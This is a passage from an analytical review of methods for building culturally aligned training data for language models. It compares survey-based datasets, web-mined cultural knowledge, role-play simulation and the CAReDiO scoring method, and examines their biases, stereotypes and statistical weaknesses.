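The survey answer determined only which side the advice should take. The woman may have ruled out striking because she feared for her job, distrusted unions or thought strikes were wrong. These reasons express different values, and the model supplied one without data on which was hers. When the developers checked 50 triplets by hand, 49 followed the direction of the survey answer, but this check did not test whether the reasons were right.

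Models may also fill such gaps with stereotypes. Another published example is based on the survey record of an Indian man over 60 with less than a primary education. The record places him in a city of at least 100,000 people, but the scenario describes him as a farmer whose family has grown rice in their village for generations.

For the size of the first release, 410,000 triplets is a safer estimate than the developers' total of about 500,000. The steps described here yield five triplets for each of 41 groups and 100 people, which makes 20,500 per country, or 410,000 for the 20 countries. The developers' training files for five of the countries are closer to this figure. They held between 17,400 and 18,884 triplets each after the developers had set aside 5% and removed overlong prompts. That implies about 18,300 to 19,900 per country before the 5% was set aside, which is just under 20,500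 and well short of the 25,000 needed for a total of 500,000.

### Scenarios without a respondent

Another conversion uses the survey's questions but not its answers. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten indicators behind Inglehart and Welzel's map into 600 forced choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a pool of scenarios set in families, workplaces and legal matters. Dang and colleagues picked 200 for each setting, aiming for clear dilemmas and avoiding near-duplicates. Each scenario has two options, which represent opposite ends of one of the map's axes.

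For instance, the question of how important religion is in a person's life becomes a scenario in which an employee must support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Neither choice is tied to a country, so a developer training a model on Vietnamese values would still have to find out which one most Vietnamese people prefer. Dang and colleagues used half of the scenarios to find directions in a model's internal activations that shift its choices along an axis, and the other half for testing.

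A scenario can show how people act on a value, which an abstract rating cannot, but it may measure something other than that value. For example, a devout Hindu whose employer closes only for Christian festivals might support elective holidays precisely because religion matters to her.

Dang and colleagues examined this risk more directly than PLURAL's developers could, because the IVS respondents are anonymous and nobody can ask them whether they would prefer the replies written in their name. Two people and a language model first reviewed the 300 test scenarios for relevance, neutrality and realism, and 296 passed by majority vote. Then 65 Vietnamese people answered the ten original survey questions and 30 matching scenarios. If the conversion works, people who call God very important should also choose the religious option more often in the scenarios.

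They did, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlations were 0.58 for respect for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for children's independence. Dang and colleagues count six of the ten indicators as successes because each had a statistically significant result on at least one of two tests. But one of the six, trust in other people, had a correlation of −0.30. This suggests that more trusting respondents chose the trusting option less often, so five is a fairer count.

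The scenarios failed because they test something different from the survey questions. The survey asks how happy people are, but the scenarios on happiness require a choice between happiness and duty. Those on national pride require a choice between nationalism and cosmopolitanism, although a person can be proud of her country and open to the world. The reviewers had approved nearly all of these scenarios, so a reader's judgement that a scenario fits its question is weak evidence that it does. PLURAL's models had to extrapolate in the same way from 41 groups of survey questions.

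### What surveys secure and what they lack

The best reason to start from a survey is that interviewers reach people whom online recruitment misses, such as Indian men over 60 with little schooling. When PLURAL's developers recruited 68 Indians online to judge their trained models, 52 were under 30 and none was over 60.

Converting the data can lose some of this advantage. PLURAL's samples match each country on sex, age and education, but the developers did not balance them by religion, language or region, which matter a great deal in countries like India and Malaysia. They also considered only demographic make-up when testing sample size. With 100 respondents per country, the estimated share who hold an opinion can easily be off by 10 percentage points, and the estimated difference between two countries by 14. The cultural distance between Canada and the United States, which are both in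 the dataset, corresponds to a typical gap in opinion of only about 16 points, so on many single questions, 100 people from each country could not reliably show which population is more in favour.

Surveys also use the same questions for everyone, so a developer can calculate how far a belief in one country differs from beliefs elsewhere. Text from books or websites seldom allows this comparison. But each question has to make sense in every country, which rules out most topics specific to one country. For example, no worldwide survey includes a question about what a Chinese groom's family should pay for. The WVS has extra modules for particular countries and regions, but Zhao and colleagues left these out because too few people had answered them.

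Survey answers lack context for a similar reason. An interviewer with hundreds of questions has no time to ask when a rule has exceptions or whom it applies to. In PLURAL and the forced-choice scenarios, a language model supplies that context in English, whatever language the respondent spoke. Cultural detail can therefore come from the model's existing associations with a country, which the survey was supposed to correct.

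PLURAL also has no step that selects for examples distinctive of a country, though its developers had the data to add one. The subject-matter filter selects beliefs by whether they are about how people should act, not by whether countries differ on them. Every group of questions then gets five triplets per person, so a subject on which nearly everyone agrees takes up as much of the dataset as one on which opinion is divided. The developers spread their 20 countries across the regions of the cultural map, which makes the set of countries varied but doesn't make any example more characteristic of its own country.

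The dispreferred answers don't supply the contrast between countries either, because they contradict one respondent. Many Brazilians would join the strike, and many people in Japan or Germany would refuse. A pair built from this woman's answer therefore distinguishes cautious people from militant ones at least as much as it distinguishes Brazilians from people elsewhere.

A developer could use the survey to better decide how many triplets each of PLURAL's 41 groups should get. Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the fixation index to whole questionnaires, but it also works for a single question, so it can rank the groups by how strongly they separate, for example, Japan from China. The highest-ranked groups could get more triplets, with a dispreferred answer that reflects the common view in China. Groups on which the two countries agree would still need some triplets, but fewer.

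## Training data gathered from existing text

Surveys leave out most subjects that matter in only one country, but people often write about these subjects on travel sites, in forums and in video comments. Developers can train a model on a large body of text in a community's language, or search the web for individual statements about a culture and turn them into training examples.

### Text in the local language

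Several companies and research groups have built models for Indian languages, often by training an existing model further on Indian text. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six of these models with six general-purpose ones. They first placed all twelve on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. When the questions were in English and named no country, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States is, so an average American's answers would have represented Indians better than any of these models did.

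They then took 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans clearly differ. For each question, they subtracted a model's similarity to the American answers from its similarity to the Indian ones, and divided the result by the gap between the two countries. A score of −1 means fully American and +1 fully Indian. No model leaned significantly towards India, and Sarvam-M, the best Indian model, scored −0.22. In the survey, 53% of Indians said that military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern their country. Sarvam-M gave 98% of its probability to "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. Asking in Hindi raised the scores by only 0.06 on average.

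Agarwal and colleagues suspect the training data. The developers of three of the models had machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages and added only a little original Hindi text, such as 6,000 how-to articles. Translating advice doesn't change its content. The study therefore shows that fluency is not enough to capture cultural values, but it can't show how a large body of text written by Indians for Indians would affect a model, because hardly any of these models were trained on one.

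In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) separated language from content more cleanly. They trained a small multilingual model, mT5, on the same sentences from the Bible, the Quran and Wikipedia in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian, then asked it 237 WVS questions in 13 languages, some of which overlapped with the training languages. If a language carried its speakers' values, training in Korean should have changed different answers from training in Farsi, but on average only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. The model's answers still matched the survey data poorly. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites a similar result for Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, in which models' multilingual skill was not consistently linked to how well they matched WVS data.

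### Three ways to mine the web

Searching for statements about a culture gives a developer more control over content. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) describes CANDLE, an early system for doing this. Two later datasets, CultureBank and CultureInstruct, were built in broadly the same steps from different material.

| | CANDLE | CultureBank | CultureInstruct |
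|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | 365 million English web pages | 720,000 English TikTok comments, later also Reddit | 2.5 billion documents |
| **Filter** | General statements on subjects such as food, clothing and rituals | A classifier for cultural content (79% accurate) | Keywords for 11 topics, then similarity to ten cultural datasets |
| **Extraction** | Keeps the original sentence | A model fills in fields such as group, setting and behaviour (82% accurate) | A model writes questions and answers about each document |
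| **Duplicates** | Clusters similar sentences and summarises each cluster | Does the same, with at least five comments per cluster | Removes near-copies (similarity above 0.90) |
| **Attribution** | The place, religion or occupation named in the sentence | The group named in the comment | No separate step |
| **Check** | People found 84% of statements about places plausible and 61% distinctive | People could trace 93% to other online sources and found 85% meaningful | A model rated 87% excellent and agreed with people 71% of the time |
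| **Result** | 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters | About 23,000 descriptions | 430,000 instructions |

CANDLE's figures for food show how much text a developer has to discard. Of the 8 billion sentences in the source, 300 million mention one of 196 countries. Grammatical rules then keep 13 million general statements, such as "Germans like their currywurst", and drop personal ones, such as "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". A language model estimates the probability that each remaining sentence implies "This text is about food". A sentence passes if the probability is at least 0.5 and no unwanted topic, such as politics or business, scores above 0.3. Grouping and a final clean-up reduce the 769,000 sentences that pass to 8,800 clusters.

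For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) collected comments on videos with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". A typical record describes Norwegians who let children eat sweets only on Saturdays. Each record has an agreement level, which is the share of comments in its cluster that support the statement. This was an attempt to preserve disagreement within a culture, which a plain list of facts would hide, but the level can be based on as few as five comments. One record with full agreement describes Alabamians as enjoying visits to "In and Out", apparently a burger chain from California.

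Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) built *CultureInstruct* for developers to use directly in fine-tuning. They cut 2.5 billion documents to 214,000 and had a model write 1.5 million tasks about them, such as answering a question, summarising a passage or completing a sentence. For a text on Vietnamese food, one question asks for the cuisine's characteristic flavours, and the answer comes from the text. After removing near-copies, they dropped a tenth of each remaining cluster to make the collection more varied.

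The human checks are weaker than they appear from the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues used crowdworkers from a platform whose workers come mostly from the United States and India, and encouraged them to search the web when they didn't know whether a statement was true. Shi and colleagues considered the claims too hard to verify, so they instead checked whether information about a custom existed online. A stereotype repeated on many websites could pass both checks.

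### Distinctiveness from counting

CANDLE's ranking adapts a method that search engines have long used to find the words that characterise a document. A word that appears in every document does little to distinguish one from another, so it gets a low weight. The same reasoning applies to cultures. If a dataset covers N cultures and a statement appears for n of them, the statement's inverse frequency is ln(N/n). A statement found for 2 of 15 cultures scores ln(15/2), or about 2.0, and one found for all 15 scores ln(1), which is 0.

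Nguyen and colleagues count sentences instead of cultures. They replace the name of each country with a blank, so that "Tea is popular in China" and "Tea is popular in Turkey" become identical, and then compare the summaries of all clusters on the same subject. Two clusters count as making the same statement if their embedding similarity is at least 0.8. The score is

distinctiveness = ln(sentences in all clusters / sentences in clusters that make the same statement),

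rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CANDLE's final ranking averages it with three other scores: the size of the cluster, the share of nouns in its summary (as a sign of specific content) and how clearly the sentences belong to the subject.

Counting sentences can make a habit shared by every country score as more distinctive than a famous dish eaten in only one. In a collection of 3,000 sentences about food in 15 countries, the dish might appear in 300 sentences and score ln(3,000/300), or 2.3. A habit shared by all 15 countries, but so ordinary that only ten sentences per country mention it, would score ln(3,000/150), or 3.0. The cluster-size score favors the dish, but a developer who wants to know what separates cultures would do better to count cultures rather than sentences.

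Either version treats a missing statement as evidence that a culture lacks the custom. The web contains far more English text about Japan than about Laos, so a custom common to both may be recorded only for Japan and seem unique to it. Surveys avoid this problem because people in every culture surveyed answer the same question.

### What clustering merges

Web pages repeat one another, so a developer who kept every sentence would train a model mostly on a few popular facts. CANDLE and CultureBank both convert sentences into vectors and start with each one as its own cluster. They then repeatedly join the two closest clusters, and CANDLE stops when the next pair is further apart than a set limit. "Fried rice is a popular Chinese dish" and "One of the most popular Chinese foods is fried rice" end up in the same cluster, and its size records how often people say this. CultureInstruct instead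 removes the extra copies and so loses the count, which is the only sign in the text of how widely known something is.

Because embeddings capture topics better than positions, clustering can also merge statements that differ in an important detail. If half the statements about a country say that sons should support their elderly parents and the other half say that daughters should, they would probably end up in one cluster. A summary might then read "children should support their parents", omitting the detail a young woman would need to know what her family expects of her. CANDLE's list of key terms for each cluster has a similar weakness, since it keeps only terms that appear in more than 60% of the sentences.

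Shi and colleagues worried that contradictory statements, such as "Japanese people tip" and "Japanese people do not tip", would land in different clusters, making agreement impossible to calculate. They therefore added an optional step that rewrites negative statements as positive ones and marks them as disagreement. A model then summarises each cluster and is instructed to include only the dominant opinion, so the minority view survives at most as a lower agreement level. For Australia, the summary states that tipping is not common, with an agreement level of 0.5. A model trained on the summary alone would learn a rule that only half of the comments support. The 0.5 may instead refer to the positive version of the statement, in which case it is the share of comments that reject the rule.

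The clusters are also poorly separated. Shi and colleagues report an average silhouette score of 0.14. This score compares how close an item is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one, where 1 means clear separation and 0 means none. The clustering therefore probably combined several customs into one record in some cases and split one custom across two records in others.

### Who writes, and about what

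People rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. Researchers call the resulting gap between text and reality reporting bias. Shi and colleagues acknowledge it in their own data, since people often post about a culture only when something has surprised or shocked them, which leaves ordinary, widely shared behaviour underrepresented. Their extraction step makes this worse because they instruct the model to leave out practices that are common across cultures. Care for family and friends, which people nearly everywhere rank first among their values, would therefore seldom appear in the dataset. The instruction helps them find distinctive examples but makes the data less representative.

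Surprise also tends to come from outsiders. Much of what appears under "#cultureshock" presumably comes from travellers and migrants, and one CultureBank record describes Americans in France confused by electricity bills. CANDLE favours outsiders less obviously. It requires a sentence to name a country, but an Indonesian writing for other Indonesians has little reason to begin with "In Indonesia". Its filter for general statements also removes first-person accounts, in which members of a culture often describe how they live. Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets record whose perspective each description comes from.

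Language further narrows the range of writers. CANDLE and CultureBank use only English text, as does *CRAFT* (2024), a method for mining instructions about three regions. *CRAFT* lists this as a limitation because cultural concepts are often tied to a language. A Vietnamese farmer who never writes in English can appear in these sources only through what other people write. TikTok's users are probably also younger than the general population, but CultureBank doesn't record age, so developers can't correct for this.

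The choice of platform also affects which topics the data covers. Records about exchange between cultures or about community and identity make up 39% of the Reddit data but under 12% of the TikTok data, where etiquette is the largest topic. Neither mix reflects how much these topics matter to the people described.

### Customs are easier to find than values

These methods select for what is visible and easy to state in one sentence, as customs are. Food and drink account for 45% of CANDLE's clusters about places. CANDLE's filter also rejects sentences about politics and business, where beliefs about authority, work and fairness often appear. In the TikTok part of CultureBank, family, marriage and religion together make up only about 6% of records, fewer than food and alcohol. The safety filters may have removed some discussion of values, because people who argue about abortion or homosexuality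 often use language that such filters treat as toxic.

Pham and colleagues found the same shortage in CultureInstruct, a much larger collection in which religion and history are the biggest topics and social life makes up 4.35%. They explain that text about social life is hard to find on the public web, and they added CultureBank to their training data mainly to make up for this shortage. Even the share for religion is a poor measure of how much the data covers values, since a question about the date of a festival counts as religion.

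Inferring the value from the custom requires guessing people's reasons, as a model had to do for the respondent in PLURAL's strike example. Norwegian parents who allow sweets only on Saturdays may care about self-control, healthy teeth or giving the whole family a treat to look forward to.

### Why developers still use it

People writing text choose their own subjects, so they may mention customs that a survey designer in another country would be unlikely to ask about, such as Saturday sweets. Text can also include the reason for a custom, which a survey answer lacks. For example, CANDLE includes the statement that Chinese people wear new clothes at New Year to symbolise new beginnings.

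Text covers groups that national surveys don't report on separately. CultureBank has descriptions of 730 groups from TikTok and 1,850 from Reddit, including Californians, Italian Americans and international students. It also records the years in which people wrote the comments, so developers can look for change over time. Processing the text can also be quick. Once the text was prepared, CANDLE took about 12 hours on a large computing cluster to process all 196 countries.

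Mined statements can also be more specific than those a language model generates on request. When Nguyen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for sentences about notable clothing in China, it generated a statement that people there wear coats and scarves in winter. They then gave GPT-3 five statements about an unnamed country and asked it to identify the country. It was correct 75% of the time with CANDLE's statements and 58% of the time with its own. The comparison somewhat favours CANDLE, because its five statements were the highest-ranked for interest, while GPT-3's were those it had generated most often. The gap may also be smaller with current models, since GPT-3 is long out of date.

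Existing text is therefore more useful for choosing what to ask people about than for measuring how many hold a view. A developer can learn from CultureBank that tipping or children's sweets are worth asking about, but its agreement levels describe only the people who happened to comment. To find out how many Australians or Norwegians hold a view, the developer still has to survey a representative sample of them.

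## Training data written by models playing members of a culture

Survey answers come without reasons, and text from the web covers customs better than values. A language model told to answer as an Egyptian can fill both gaps, because it will state an opinion, defend it and apply it to any situation. Three projects have used this kind of role-play to write training data, so much of the cultural content in that data comes from what the model already associates with a country.

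### A debate between two agents

In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) wanted more varied opinions than CultureLLM, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, had produced by rewording survey questions. They had two copies of GPT-3.5 discuss each question. One played Lily, an English speaker, in every conversation. The other played a delegate from one of eight cultures, again defined by language: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The design draws on a psychological theory that people think harder about a subject when they meet someone who disagrees.

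Each conversation starts from a question in the WVS or the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, together with the target culture's answer. In one example, the agents discuss the WVS statement about making one's parents proud. Abdul, the Arab delegate, strongly agrees and says that he measures his own success by his parents' happiness. Lily prefers to balance family expectations with personal happiness. The prompt has to tell Abdul to stay consistent with the survey answer, because without this instruction his opinions contradicted those of Arab respondents.

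GPT-4 then extracts the delegate's opinions and compares each with the survey answer. It keeps those that support the answer, drops irrelevant ones, and rewrites and rechecks any that contradict it. To reduce repetition, Li and colleagues group the remaining opinions into at most ten clusters by embedding similarity and pick one at random from each. About 4,100 survey questions with answers became 41,000 training examples. One reads: "Strongly agree. I equate my parents' happiness and satisfaction to my own success."

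The survey determines the direction of each opinion, but the model invents the reasons, as in PLURAL. The clustering is also a weak filter. If a conversation yields ten opinions or fewer, each gets its own cluster, so all of them are kept. The clustering runs separately for each conversation, so the same reason can recur in every discussion about parents.

The topics are closer to values than the topics in datasets mined from the web. In a version of the data written by GPT-4, 60% of the content concerned beliefs, 30% norms and 11% customs. The method does less to ensure that the opinions are distinctive to a culture. Delegates debate only Lily, so a Korean delegate never debates a Chinese one. An opinion can also enter the dataset even if Lily shares it. The debates are friendlier than the theory calls for. Li and colleagues had a model rate a sample of them, and it classified 81% of the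 statements as expressing understanding of the other culture.

### Answers that change with the prompt

In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) propose CultureSPA, a method that needs survey questions but no survey answers. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, examples from 260 WVS questions and had it write 1,000 new ones on each of the survey's 13 topics. They then removed 153 faulty questions, leaving 12,847.

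The model then answered every question 19 times, once as "a real person with your own set of values", with no country named, and once as someone from each of 18 countries, such as China, Kenya and Germany. Xu and colleagues kept a country's answer only if it differed from the answer given with no country named. This left 62,127 examples, or 27% of the roughly 231,000 question-country pairs. They reason that an answer that never changes probably reflects the model's own bias, while one that changes probably reflects what the model knows about the country.

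One of the generated questions asks whether people facing a moral dilemma rely mainly on their own moral compass, on religious teachings or on the values of their community. Suppose that a developer runs the test on this question for China, Japan and South Korea. (Only China is among the 18 countries, and the answers below are invented.)

| The model plays someone from | First case | Kept? | Second case | Kept? |
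|---|---|---|---|---|
| No named country | Own compass | – | Own compass | – |
| China | Community | Yes | Community | Yes |
| Japan | Community | Yes | Own compass | No |
| South Korea | Community | Yes | Community | Yes |

In the first case, the same example enters all three countries' data. It separates East Asia from the model's default but doesn't help a model tell Japan from China. In the second case, only Japan's answer differs from both neighbours', but the test discards it because it matches the default. Comparing each country with the other two would exclude Japan's answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

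The selection also depends on the model's default answers, so a model with different defaults would select different examples for every country. Llama 3's answers changed least when it played an American, so the United States contributed few examples. Its defaults were already largely American, so the small number is little evidence of how distinctive American values are. The test also counts changes of any size equally, so moving from 7 to 8 on a ten-point scale counts the same as moving from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they make little use of the size of the change.

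Few of the values that most countries share remain in the dataset. A model asked how important family is will probably answer "very important" whether it is playing a Kenyan, a German or nobody in particular, so the test removes the question for all of them. The dataset therefore risks the error described earlier for Singapore's teachers.

In a variant, Xu and colleagues told the model to think first about three similar cultures and three different ones. For China, the similar cultures were Russia, Ukraine and Ethiopia, because the comparison drew only on the 18 countries. The number of examples rose to 77,086, but the researchers still made the selection by comparing each answer with the default.

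The quality checks covered the questions but not the answers. GPT-4o reviewed 260 of the questions and rated 88.5% of them complete, coherent and on topic. Some questions that passed the filter are still strange, such as one asking how important it is to the respondent that new technology increase income inequality. Corruption and security were among the topics on which answers changed most, although many questions about them concern how things are rather than how people ought to act.

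### Role-played encounters

People often show their values in how they treat others, without stating an opinion. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tried to capture this with a method called CLCA. The method imitates how children learn a culture, which is by copying adults and working out what they intend. The data covers China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom.

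GPT-4 first adapts existing social scenarios to each country, for example by moving a scene from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Each scenario has two characters with private goals, and Llama 3.1 70B plays both. Its instructions put into words the country's scores on Hofstede's dimensions and its place on Inglehart and Welzel's map. They describe China, for instance, as "highly hierarchical, moderately collective" and "highly restrained".

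Liu and colleagues used Llama to generate two dialogues for each of 1,056 scenarios. GPT-4 then judged whether each dialogue was well written and fitted the culture, and reviewed its own judgements. About a quarter of the dialogues (509) remained, with 37% kept for the United Kingdom and 17% for Japan. Llama may have written worse Japanese dialogues, or GPT-4 may have accepted a narrower range of behaviour as Japanese.

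In the last step, a model labels the intent behind each turn and any cultural expectation it identifies. In one dialogue, Li Wei, a 35-year-old security guard in a shopping mall, tells a 45-year-old tourist named Zhang Qi that the restroom is down the hallway and offers to escort him there. The label attributes the offer to the respect that Chinese custom requires towards an older person. But neither man mentions age, and a guard in Mexico City might make the same offer. The labelling prompt called for an explanation in terms of social or cultural expectations, which makes a model more likely to give one. The share of labels that mention such expectations ranged from 30% for the United Kingdom to 53% for Mexico.

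Two people from each country reviewed the labels in five dialogues. They accepted 79% of the cultural labels overall, but only 61% for Germany. Liu and colleagues also found that one reviewer could call material excellent while another called the same material impossible for the culture.

CLCA does not test whether a dialogue is distinctive to its target culture. GPT-4 checks whether the dialogue fits that culture, so one that would fit any culture passes. Differences between cultures have to come from the descriptions in the prompt and the model's own associations, and the descriptions are coarse. The descriptions of China and Mexico are identical on three of Hofstede's six dimensions, and Germany and the United Kingdom have the same description of their place on the map.

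### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

None of these projects compared its simulated people in detail with real people answering the same questions. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson made that comparison for 16 groups in the United States, defined by race, gender, age and disability, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They recruited 3,200 people, some to answer open questions as themselves and others to imitate a group they didn't belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, played members of each group 100 times per question.

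Wang and colleagues tested whether the models' answers were more like those of a group's members or those of outsiders imitating them. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. They compared the answers of four models using six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

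The error varied by group and task. On political questions, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in only 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, against 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision. In narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the effect largely disappeared. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the training text, which seldom identifies its author's group. Text that does name a group is often written about its members by outsiders, much like the comments that travellers post under "#cultureshock".

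Wang and colleagues' second finding, which they call flattening, was more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than real members of the groups on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five positions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five across 100 attempts. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, turned GPT-4's text into nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

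The earlier evidence of flattening came from American groups and models from 2023, but newer work also finds it across countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compares simulated and real survey answers on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. When a model played a "typical person", its answers fell among those of the Catholic European countries. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way to that country's real position, and they varied much less than the answers of its people.

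*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) looks for the cause of the flattening, using profiles built from WVS data in 12 countries. It finds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, already makes the flattening worse. Newer assistants therefore don't necessarily give more varied answers. The paper also cites Kolluri and colleagues (2026), who put the bias in purely synthetic answers at 24% to 86% and corrected it with answers from real people.

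Simulations can also exaggerate what makes a group different. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), a study of simulated survey populations, calls this caricature and examines it alongside flattening. Both would occur if a model gave every Japanese character the same exaggerated deference. CultureSPA's test would not prevent this, because an exaggerated answer differs from the default at least as clearly as an accurate one.

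### The case for simulated members

Supporters can reply that a cultural value dataset has a different purpose from an opinion poll. If 80% of a country's people hold a belief and a model playing them states it every time, the model overstates how common the belief is but still supplies the prevailing one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) asks whether simulated users tell researchers more about individuals than demographic data does, but a developer who only wants widely known, shared beliefs doesn't need information about individuals. Daryani and colleagues' results offer some support, since recent models estimated a population's average answers much better once the prompt named the country.

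This reply answers the flattening objection better than the misportrayal objection. It works only if the model states the belief that prevails among the culture's members, and the model playing Abdul needed the survey to determine which side to take. It also fails for questions on which no single answer prevails in a country.

Asking the model more often cannot show whether its answers reflect the culture. Suppose a developer has the model play 50 informants, and on each true/false question every informant gives the model's favoured answer 95% of the time. Two informants will then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the questions. Under cultural consensus theory, this agreement gives each informant an estimated competence of 0.9. The informants would appear highly competent even if every favoured answer were an outsider's stereotype, because they are not independent. The simulated raters that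 Yao and colleagues use to score examples have the same problem.

The other argument, made by Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, is that human data is too expensive or laborious to collect at scale. The cost depends on what the developer asks for. At the $12 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, a multiple-choice answer that takes 30 seconds costs 10 cents, and a written explanation that takes five minutes costs $1. Replacing CulturePark's 41,000 examples with written explanations would cost about $41,000. Having 100 people in each of 18 countries answer all of CultureSPA's questions would cost about $2.3 million, but having them answer 500 well-chosen questions would cost $90,000. These estimates leave out the cost of recruitment, translation and reaching people who aren't online.

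Wang and colleagues accept simulation in some cases, such as pilot studies, studies where it supplements human participants, and research that would otherwise be too expensive. A developer could, for example, use simulated debates to collect possible reasons for a survey answer and then ask members of the culture which reasons they recognise.

The cost argument for simulation is strongest for communities that surveys and the web barely cover, but models are also likely to represent those communities least accurately. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* cites a finding by Qu and Wang (2024) that simulated WVS answers are much less accurate for non-Western and non-English-speaking populations. CultureSPA's selection adds to this risk. The model's answers changed most when it played people from Asia and Africa, so countries in those regions supply a large part of the data. CulturePark and CLCA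 mostly avoid the problem by covering well-documented cultures, so they provide little evidence about how simulation would work for less documented ones.

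## Scoring examples for representativeness and distinctiveness

CultureSPA kept every answer that changed when the prompt named a country, and CLCA kept every dialogue that a judging model rated suitable for the country. Neither method measured how central an example is to a culture or how well it sets that culture apart. Yao and colleagues tried to measure both with CAReDiO, which scores each candidate example for representativeness and distinctiveness, rewrites the questions and answers to raise the scores, and keeps the highest-scoring examples.

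The first version, from April 2025, covered five cultures and used simple scoring rules. The March 2026 version, which Yao and colleagues presented at ICML that year, covers 15 countries and derives its scores from information theory, the mathematics of how much one observation reveals about another. They credit this derivation for much of their data's advantage over data from plain role-play.

### The ideal objective

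Call the question x, the answer y and the target culture c. Let p_c(x, y) be the probability of finding that question and answer together in the culture, if someone could sample from everything its members say. Yao and colleagues want examples that meet two conditions:

- p_c(x, y) is as high as possible.
- The average of the same probability over the K non-target cultures is as low as possible. With 15 countries, K is 14.

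This scoring matches the verbal definitions well. An answer that 80% of Poles would give is more representative than one that 2% would give. If nobody outside Poland would give the rarer answer, that answer is more distinctive, and a developer has to weigh representativeness against distinctiveness.

These probabilities are known only for a few hundred fixed survey questions, not for free-form answers. Yao and colleagues therefore replace each condition with a quantity that a language model can estimate.

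### Writing and rewriting the examples

A model first writes 100 questions on each topic. The topics include Schwartz's ten values, Hofstede's six dimensions and the themes of the World Values Survey, along with norms and everyday behaviour, such as gender roles, duties to family, saving and schooling. Under the prompt's instructions, the questions must be about widely accepted beliefs that apply across many situations, and they must not name the country, so that people anywhere can be asked the same question.

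The model then answers as a member of the target culture, in at most 150 words. It receives simulated answers from people in other countries and has to stress what is unique to its own culture. This step uses the same psychological theory as CulturePark's debates, but here a model playing a Korean can respond to people from several countries instead of just one English speaker.

After the answers are scored, a model uses them and both scores to rewrite the question. The rewrite aims to keep the points that scored well, avoid those that scored badly and bring out how the country differs from others. The new question goes back to the answering step, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. The whole process uses prompts, without any training. Yao and colleagues report that the scores rise mostly in the first round.

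The April 2025 version gives an example of such a revision. The original question, "How important does family mean to you?", gets much the same answer everywhere. For collectivist cultures, it becomes a question about how the roles of elders influence family decisions, and for individualist cultures, about what people think of family members being independent from each other. These questions should draw out more distinctive answers. But the first assumes that elders do influence decisions, and neither would show that people in both kinds of culture put family before almost anything else.

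For the final selection, each example gets a total score that combines representativeness, distinctiveness and a diversity term, each with its own weight. The diversity term uses embedding similarity to favour examples that differ from the rest. The method ranks examples by total score and selects from the top, skipping any whose similarity to an earlier pick exceeds 0.85. It stops when it reaches the number of examples the developer has the resources to train on.

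The cut-off limits repetition, but it can also hide disagreement. Embedding similarity does not reliably indicate whether two answers take the same position, so the method may drop an answer that contradicts a higher-scoring one on the same topic.

### The representativeness score

Yao and colleagues base this score on cultural consensus theory, with a language model playing the informants. The score from each of these raters is

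Δ = log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x).

The first term uses the probability of culture c after the rater has seen the question and the answer, and the second uses its probability given the question alone. Suppose a question leaves all 15 countries equally likely, so Japan starts at 1/15, and the answer raises Japan's probability to 3/5. The ratio is 9, so Δ is ln 9, or about 2.2. An answer that leaves Japan at 1/15 scores 0, and one that makes Japan less likely scores below 0.

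CAReDiO combines the scores of more than 20 raters. Fifteen are ordinary people whose demographic details come from real WVS respondents. The others are experts on the culture, such as sociologists (three according to the main text, five according to the appendix), and three cross-cultural researchers from other countries.

The April 2025 version scored examples without raters. It grouped similar examples into clusters and scored representativeness by either the size of the cluster or how well a model did on a quiz about the culture after seeing a few examples from the cluster. It multiplied this score by a distinctiveness score, which was the average embedding distance between the target culture's answer and answers from four other countries. Cluster size was at least meant to measure how common a point is, but it measured how often the model had repeated itself.

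Yao and colleagues justify Δ with a proposition about training. If the true probabilities of two answers to the same question in the culture differ by less than some small amount, training on the answer with the higher Δ produces a larger gradient, which changes the model's weights more.

Training on an example changes a model more when the model considered the example's answer unlikely. For a one-word answer, the change is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it. An answer assigned a probability of 2% therefore has more than twice the effect of one assigned 60% (0.98 against 0.40). If both answers are about equally common in the culture, the one with the larger effect is also the one for which the model's probability is further from how common the answer is.

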